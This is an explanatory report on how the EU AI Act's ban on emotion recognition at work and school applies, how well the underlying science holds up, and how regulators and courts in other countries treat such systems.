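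The definition also excludes software that only detects an obvious expression or gesture, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy does count as emotion recognition.

FACS makes the same distinction between a movement and its meaning. The definition covers a program that reports anger, but not one that reports only lowered brows (action unit 4). This makes scientific sense because it is doubtful that feelings can be inferred from movements. But software can pressure people without inferring what they feel. The doors at Canon's Beijing office opened when an employee smiled, whatever the employee felt, so the ban might not prevent an employer in the EU from installing similar doors.

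### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) confirms that the ban applies to both providers and users of these systems. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and exempts only systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

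The article does not mention biometric data, so read alone it would cover a program that searches employees' emails for signs of anger. Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines that limit it to inferences from biometric data. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government takes the same view in *Forbudt brug af AI*.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the article differently. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines and interfere most with the freedoms of others.

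### How the guidelines decide particular cases

The table shows how the ban applies to some common products under the Commission's guidelines. A system that is not banned may still have to meet other requirements.

| Use | Banned? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A school infers students' attention from their webcams | Yes | The Commission treats attention and interest like emotions |
| Exam software tracks where a student is looking | No | It infers no emotion |
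| A call centre infers employees' anger from their voices | Yes | They are at work |
| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | No | Customers are not at work |
| An employer infers applicants' emotions in interviews | Yes | Recruitment counts as part of the workplace |
| A program infers mood from the words of a text | No | The words are not biometric data |
| A camera warns a professional driver who is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |

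The classroom cameras in Hangzhou, which sorted pupils' expressions into emotions, would clearly fall under the ban. Software that tracks attention is harder to classify. The ban would allow a program to report that a student looked away from the screen for 40 seconds but not that the student was bored, although a teacher could easily infer boredom from the report.

The ban applies if a school requires pupils to use an emotion recognition app at home, but not if a family chooses a similar app for itself. Schools cannot avoid the ban by processing the images on the student's own device, as Luján-Mora's Moodle system does, because the software still infers an emotion from a face.

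Whether the ban applies in a call centre depends on whose voice the software analyses. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban covers inferring workers' emotions but not tracking customers' emotions. The Commission allows emotion recognition for training employees if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. MetLife's supervisors could see its voice-analysis results on a dashboard, which would make that condition hard to meet.

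A recording usually contains both the customer's voice and the agent's. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* advises organisations to adopt safeguards to stop their systems detecting workers' emotional states. Even with these safeguards, an employer could rank its agents by how angry their customers sounded. The software would infer only the customers' emotions, but the results would affect the agents. The ban does not clearly cover this, although AI systems that evaluate workers' performance will be subject to the high-risk rules.

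The guidelines extend the ban to applicants in job interviews. A vendor might still argue that its software does not infer emotions. HireVue's models, for example, did not need to label an applicant happy or angry. If a court accepted this argument, the ban would not cover a product that judged people by their faces, though the high-risk rules on recruitment would eventually apply.

Because the ban excludes text, it depends on the source of an inference instead of its accuracy. An employer may infer that an employee is frustrated from the words of a chat, but not from the employee's face or typing rhythm, which is a behavioural characteristic. In Dragut and colleagues' experiment with a humanoid robot, GPT-4 matched people's reported feelings more often from their words than the facial software did from their faces.

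A system that warns tired drivers needs no exception, because it does not infer an emotion. Software that detects a bus driver's anger would need the safety exception. The Commission limits that exception to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud. It also does not count general monitoring of stress or burnout at work as a medical use.

### Recital 44 and the evidence

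In recital 44, the European Union expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. It notes that expressions vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the systems' main shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review names the same three shortcomings. The recital leaves out validity, the review's fourth criterion.

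The meta-analyses of facial movement support the concern about reliability. Most studies do not report specificity, so there is less direct evidence on it. On generalisability, the Himba and Hadza results support the recital, but Cowen and Keltner's videos showed similar patterns across world regions. These findings are compatible, since expressions can vary considerably between cultures and still have a good deal in common.

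The review's criteria are about how facial movements relate to emotions, but the recital applies them to software. Some software also uses the voice, or facial patterns that no psychologist has proposed, so weak evidence that a scowl signals anger does not prove that every product fails. The tests that compared software with people's own reports of their emotions are more relevant to the recital, but they were small and covered few products. They are better grounds for caution than for claiming that emotion recognition is impossible.

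Denmark's agency makes the stronger claim that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data. This fits most of the evidence on felt emotion, but not the recent results on perceived emotion, which even small AI models can sometimes judge as well as an expert. Recital 44 does not distinguish between felt and perceived emotion.

More accurate software would not remove every reason for the ban, because the recital also lists the intrusiveness of these systems as a concern. Accurate readings of employees' moods would reduce their privacy more than inaccurate ones would.

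### Why the ban stops at work and school

Weak science alone cannot justify banning emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, because a program that misreads a pupil is likely to misread a suspect too. Recital 44 also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor. An employee who refuses monitoring may lose their job, and a student cannot easily change schools. Lawmakers feared that this imbalance, combined with intrusive software, would lead to unfair treatment of individuals or whole groups.

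If the imbalance of power in an office justifies a ban there, the greater imbalance in police custody and asylum interviews seems to justify one too. A detainee can't leave, and an asylum seeker may have to convince an official that they are telling the truth.

The negotiations explain the ban's scope better than the recital does. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in workplaces, education, law enforcement and border management. National governments had not included such a ban in their negotiating position, and they wanted the police to have more freedom to use AI. The compromise kept the ban only for workplaces and education.

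Governments can argue that courts supervise the police, and that preventing serious crime justifies methods that would not be justified for measuring employees' enthusiasm. This argument works only if the software helps prevent crime, and even the highly accurate program imagined earlier for screening travellers would flag mostly innocent people. It would be inconsistent to distrust emotion recognition in an office but assume it is that accurate at a border.

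The EU's data protection authorities had called for a much wider ban in June 2021, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. Campaign groups including Access Now and European Digital Rights later called for a complete ban, arguing that the technology was unreliable and that people should not have to submit to such analysis in any setting. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, but it would also prevent some low-risk uses, such as the smart glasses that children with autism used at home.

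### Where the ban does not apply

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which the EU permits but subjects to extra requirements. The list includes emotion recognition wherever the law allows it. Separate entries cover polygraphs and similar tools in law enforcement and migration, so a lie detector like iBorderCtrl would be high-risk rather than banned.

The vendor of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check its training data for bias, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it. These requirements could give customers information they now lack. However, the Act does not specify whether accuracy means agreement with annotators' labels or with what people say they feel. Regulators and standards bodies could require tests against people's own reports.

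People will also gain a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them. An applicant could then ask what part the software played, which HireVue's applicants could not easily find out. This would make some errors easier to trace, but only if people know a system was involved.

Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, and this duty does not depend on the high-risk rules. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the duty applies only where both the Act and data protection law allow the system, so an employer can't make a banned system legal by putting up a notice.

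The duty requires that people be informed, but it does not require their consent. A passenger who reads a notice at a station may have no way to reach the train without being analysed. The duty also does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so people whom the police analyse may have neither the protection of the ban nor a right to be told.

### Complaints that the ban is too broad or unclear

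Some critics think the wording leaves businesses unsure what they may do. Wolters Kluwer calls the scope of the definition and the exceptions "not entirely straightforward", and Santalu's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act?* examines the definition's ambiguities. One difficulty is that states such as stress involve both body and mind. A ring that reports a raised pulse gives a physical measurement, but if the software labels the wearer anxious, it infers an emotion.

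A vendor could also easily exploit the boundary between a readily apparent expression and an inferred emotion by replacing "unfriendly" with "smiled twice in ten minutes" and leaving managers to decide what that means. Recital 18 allows regulators to consider how an organisation uses the measurement, but they would need to know what the managers do with it.

Others may object that the ban prevents uses that workers want. Some respondents to the survey by Corvite and colleagues saw possible benefits for safety and wellbeing, but the ban has no exception for consent, so an employer cannot offer a general burnout-detection program even to volunteers. The main reply is that employees may agree because they fear the consequences of refusing. That reply is weaker when a worker chooses a private app and the employer never sees the results. The harder problem is preventing employers from coming to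 expect workers to use such apps.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act on 27 July 2026. It left the emotion recognition ban and the duty to inform people unchanged, but postponed by 16 months the high-risk requirements for uses listed in Annex III. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

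| Rule | Date of application | Highest fine for most large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| High-risk requirements in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the transparency duties already apply to any product that scores users' emotions, high-risk or not. The Commission has published guidelines on these duties, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

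The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two limits applies, so one with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €2.8 million. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but not for breaches of the bans. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same limits for a new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

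Existing high-risk systems get a further concession. If a vendor lawfully puts an emotion recognition product on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The concession gives vendors a reason to launch products early and may leave police forces using older systems for several years. It does not apply to the ban, so a program that infers employees' emotions is illegal however old it is.

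The amendments could also make bias easier to investigate. They allow a wider range of vendors and users, under safeguards, to process sensitive data, such as data on race or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Researchers need such data to compare error rates between groups. For systems that are not high-risk, however, the new provision permits this work but does not require it.

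### Enforcement and the response of vendors

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the bans would begin in August 2026, 18 months after they took effect. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

The AI Office is solely responsible for supervising many systems whose vendor also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would normally supervise a company that built an emotion recognition product on its own vision-language model. A national authority would supervise a company that built one on someone else's model, and an employer that bought either product. Exceptions include systems that police and border authorities provide.

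In Denmark, the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) enforces the emotion recognition ban, while the data protection authority handles two of the other bans, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections concerning prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing and elsewhere. Telemarketing firms might analyse their employees' voices, but other bans, such as the one on manipulation, could also apply to them. An inspection does not establish that anyone broke the law, or how the agency would apply the emotion ban in a disputed case. Authorities can also act against emotion recognition under data protection law, as some did before the Act existed.

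Vendors can adapt without giving up the technology by analyzing customers' voices instead of employees', seeking approval for a medical product, or reporting facial movements without naming emotions. Conventus Law says businesses are paying particular attention to the ban and may be somewhat reassured by the Commission's narrow reading of it. It is hard to tell which changes the Act has caused. HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act.

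## Data protection cases, laws outside the EU and company withdrawals

In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for analysing the emotions of customers who phoned it. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The case still matters because the AI Act's ban, which took effect three years later, protects workers and students but not bank customers.

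### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded every call to its customer service. Each night a program searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional states, according to the Hungarian authority's summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The program ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and employees chose whom to call back. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) gives the period investigated as May 2018 to September 2021. The bank also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

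Customers did not know about the voice analysis. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and preventing complaints, but not the analysis. The bank claimed a "legitimate interest" in keeping customers and working efficiently, a ground that can replace consent if the organisation has weighed its interests against people's rights. The authority found that the bank had not done this properly and had given customers no way to object. In its own assessment, the bank had rated the analysis high-risk but had not offered any real remedy.

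The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR, and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000). CMS lists this as Hungary's highest GDPR fine to date.

The case concerned legal basis, transparency and the right to object. The authority remarked that the results of AI are difficult to confirm and may be biased, but the 11 GDPR provisions it found the bank had infringed do not include the principle that personal data must be accurate. As CMS explains, the authority did not rule that analysing calls with AI is unlawful in itself, and it hinted that only informed consent could justify it. A bank that obtained such consent might therefore be able to run the same program without correcting its errors.

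### The São Paulo metro

In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras at seven stations. Access Now's *Brazil Expert Opinion Facial Categorization* describes how the software, made by the analytics company AdMobilize, estimated the emotion, gender and age of passengers who looked at the screens. The Brazilian consumer group Idec sued ViaQuatro for at least R$100 million in collective damages. A judge soon ordered the company to switch the cameras off while the case continued.

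ViaQuatro argued that the system processed no personal data because it only detected faces and produced statistics. In May 2021 a trial court under the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021) rejected this defence. The company had not proved that the system stored no images, and it had never asked for an expert examination of the equipment in the stations. It offered an expert report from another lawsuit, but Idec had played no part in that case and could not have questioned the expert.

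Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição added that the company would have lost even if the system identified nobody. In the judge's view, merely detecting a face seems to involve biometric data, which Brazilian law treats as sensitive. ViaQuatro needed passengers' specific consent, and it had not even told them about the cameras. The judge contrasted this commercial use with security cameras, which protect passengers. Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022) summarises the rule as requiring users' consent for any software that recognises or detects faces.

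The court awarded R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for, partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro stored the images permanently or shared them. Both sides appealed. Idec (2023) reported that the appeal judges raised the award to R$500,000 in May 2023 and that ViaQuatro could appeal again.

The campaign group Access Now had given the court an opinion on the science, in which it warned of "the lack of scientific basis for emotion detection", according to its *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). The court made no finding on that point in its 2021 judgment. Under the court's reasoning, ViaQuatro would have lost even if the software had read every passenger's mood correctly.

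The screens were more scientifically defensible than most uses of emotion recognition. Advertisers want to know how an audience reacts on average, and in the webcam study by Cowen and others, faces predicted average reactions much better than individual feelings. But commuters have no reason to be as expressive as that study's participants.

Consent is also hard to obtain on a platform, because the camera has to process a person's face before anyone can know whether that person agreed. Unless passengers opt in first, for example by pressing a button, the consent rule amounts to a ban. The AI Act is more lenient and requires a company with such screens to inform passengers, though the GDPR may require more.

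### Warnings from Britain and the Netherlands

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has addressed the science more directly than either case did. In October 2022 the ICO (2022) warned organisations to assess the risks before using emotion analysis. Stephen Bonner, its deputy commissioner, said of these technologies: "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He also said the ICO had not yet seen any that met data protection requirements, and that only systems "backed by science" would last.

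The warning threatened investigations but banned nothing. The London Underground trial that tried to detect aggression began the same month.

The ICO returned to the subject in a strategy published on 5 June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK ICO publishes AI and biometrics strategy*. In *Where we will focus*, part of that strategy, the ICO calls the science behind emotion inference "highly contested" and gives recruitment as an example of where such inference could lead to discrimination. In *Our plan of action*, it promises "a high bar" for the lawful use of systems that infer emotions or intentions from physical or behavioural characteristics.

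Nine months later, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) described work on recruitment, police facial recognition and AI agents, but none on emotion inference. In June 2026 the ICO had still not published its code of practice or further guidance on AI, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments*. So British companies know that the regulator doubts the technology, but not what evidence would satisfy it.

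The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked for comments on how the EU ban should work in practice. EPIC (2024) replied that governments should prohibit emotion recognition in every setting. The authority published a summary of the responses in February 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition in workplace*, 2025).

The Dutch privacy regulator then examined three uses that the ban mostly leaves alone: customer service, wearable devices such as smartwatches, and language models. In July 2025 it called emotion recognition "dubious and risky", according to MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). The regulator found that people do not always know when a company is using the technology, and that it is not always clear how the systems work or whether their results are reliable.

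Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* reprints the authority's statement, which says that emotional expressions are not universal. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, says that a fast heartbeat is not always a sign of fear, nor a loud voice always a sign of anger. These are sound points about specificity, but the broader claim that expressions are not universal is too simple, given the similarities between world regions in Cowen and Keltner's videos. Wolfsen also says that society should decide democratically whether it wants the technology at all, a question that better accuracy would not settle.

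The authority's most concrete demands concern recruitment software. In *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that providers must be able to establish that a system helps select the most suitable candidate, and how. They must also show that it does not discriminate and be able to explain its assessment to the candidate. The authority warns that outsiders can't tell how some online assessments predict suitability for a job, and that employers sometimes see more detailed results than applicants do. It bases its demands on the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which will not apply until December 2027.

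### Laws and claims in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, but the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 may cover software that measures a face to infer emotion. The Act requires companies to obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The violation would be collecting the scan without permission, whether or not the software inferred the right emotion.

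Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies to employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews. They must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and which general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. The Act does not require anyone to test the AI's accuracy, so an employer could comply while using a program meant to evaluate enthusiasm from facial expressions, without either the employer or the applicant knowing whether it can.

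In August 2025 Illinois adopted a stricter rule for therapy. Licensed professionals may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states" as part of their services. The rule can cover a program that analyses only a patient's words, because it does not depend on biometric data. The EU ban, by contrast, exempts systems intended for medical reasons.

California's Assembly Bill 1221, introduced in 2025, proposed a workplace rule closer to the EU's. It would bar employers from using surveillance tools that include emotion recognition, even with employees' consent.

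The Federal Trade Commission can act against scientifically unsupported claims about emotion recognition without any new law. Under its general power over deceptive practices, it requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. In a May 2023 policy statement, the Commission warned that this requirement applies to claims about the validity, accuracy or fairness of technologies that use biometric information.

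In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, had no adequate evidence for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. The settlement forbids the company to make such claims without competent and reliable testing. The case concerned software that recognises people rather than their emotions, but the Commission could similarly ask a vendor for evidence that its software detects stress.

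This power is limited because it depends on what the vendor claims. If a vendor advertised its software as "90 per cent accurate", the Commission would have to decide whether customers take that to mean that the software agrees with annotators or that it correctly identifies what people feel. A vendor that advertised only a count of smiles could easily support its claim, however its customers used the count.

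### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring and in assessing school pupils, but does not ban emotion recognition. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

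The Act requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI, but it defines users separately from the people a system affects. If an employer buys interview software to analyse applicants' faces, the employer may be the user and the applicant an affected person, so the notice might never reach the applicant.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires separate consent for its use. Cameras in public places must serve public security, and companies may not use the images for other purposes without separate consent. The facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 deal with identifying people, so they may not cover a classroom program that sorts pupils' expressions without identifying them, though the 2021 law still might.

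In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, such as AI companions. The draft would require providers to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting privacy. Providers would have to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

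Regulators here were demanding emotion recognition, but not necessarily from faces. A provider could analyse the text of a chat instead, which avoids the disputed link between feelings and facial movements but introduces other errors. The draft set no accuracy standard. Extreme distress is presumably rare among the users of a popular service, so even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms, as software screening travellers would. Gently questioning a user who is fine does little harm, but it is more intrusive for a stranger to intervene needlessly.

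New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) have narrower laws, which require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A statement about suicide is easier to check than an inferred emotion, because another person can read it. California also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which comes closer to testing whether the detection works.

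### What companies withdrew and what they still sell

Microsoft had once told customers that particular expressions communicate emotions universally. In June 2022 it announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service meant to infer emotional states. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft also withdrew features that estimated age, gender, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up.

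Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company was withdrawing emotion inference because experts had pointed to the lack of scientific consensus on how to define emotions, to the difficulty of generalising across regions, groups of people and uses, and to heightened privacy concerns. The first two reasons are close to the criticisms in Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review. HireVue, by contrast, had said facial analysis added too little to its predictions to be worth the concern it caused.

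Microsoft made an exception for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user might want to be told that a friend appears to be smiling, and the autistic children with smart glasses needed similar descriptions of faces. The exception fits Microsoft's scientific reasons if the app describes appearances, but less so if it tells the user what the friend feels.

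Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions because it feared cultural insensitivity. Amazon continued to offer emotion labels in Rekognition, the service that Network Rail used in its station trials. In its documentation, Amazon tells developers that the labels describe only the appearance of a face and that developers should not use the labels to determine someone's internal emotional state. That accurately describes what such software can do. But the labels are words such as "happy" and "fear", and a railway company that uses them to measure satisfaction is treating them as evidence of what people feel.

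Dedicated products were still available in 2026, including Hume Face, which Hallmen and colleagues tested that October. The exhibits in Shanghai that July show that companies were also developing new ones. Withdrawals have also become less effective because developers can use a general vision-language model instead of a dedicated service.

### Which legal tools address the science

The laws and cases use different tools, and most of them would let a company comply with software that does not work.

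| Tool | Example | Could ineffective software comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU workplaces and schools | No, but effective software could not comply either |
| Consent | The ViaQuatro judgment; Illinois's video interview law | Yes, if people agree |
| Transparency | The EU's duty to inform people | Yes, if the company tells them |
| Control of advertising | The US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if the vendor makes no claim it cannot support |
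| Proof of performance | The Dutch authority's demand for recruitment software | No, if the test measures what matters to the decision |

Consent gives people some control over their data, which is worth having whether or not the software works. If ViaQuatro had asked for consent, its passengers could have kept their faces out of a market survey. But consent does not make the software's results more accurate. It may even protect an employer, who can tell rejected applicants that they agreed to the analysis.

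A ban removes the need to test each product, which suits both regulators with few experts and workers who cannot safely refuse. It is harder to justify on scientific grounds alone when there is good evidence for a particular use, such as helping a child recognise a smile.

Proof that a program works addresses the science most directly, but a vendor can offer the wrong proof. For example, it might show that the program agrees with annotators when an employer needs to know whether it predicts job performance. A program might also predict job performance without detecting any emotion, in which case the vendor should not describe its output as an emotion.

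Some objections would also remain if the technology performed better. Prégent (2026) defends the social value of emotional expressions in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* and considers the risks of systems that work as intended. If a manager could use software to reliably detect when an employee was only pretending to be cheerful, the employee could no longer keep a bad morning private.

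Disclosure rules could do more to address the scientific problem if they required companies to reveal test results as well as the use of the software. The notice given to applicants could include how often the program's output had matched people's own reports of their feelings. Applicants who read that figure would understand much better what they were consenting to, and an employer who had to print it might decide not to buy the program.
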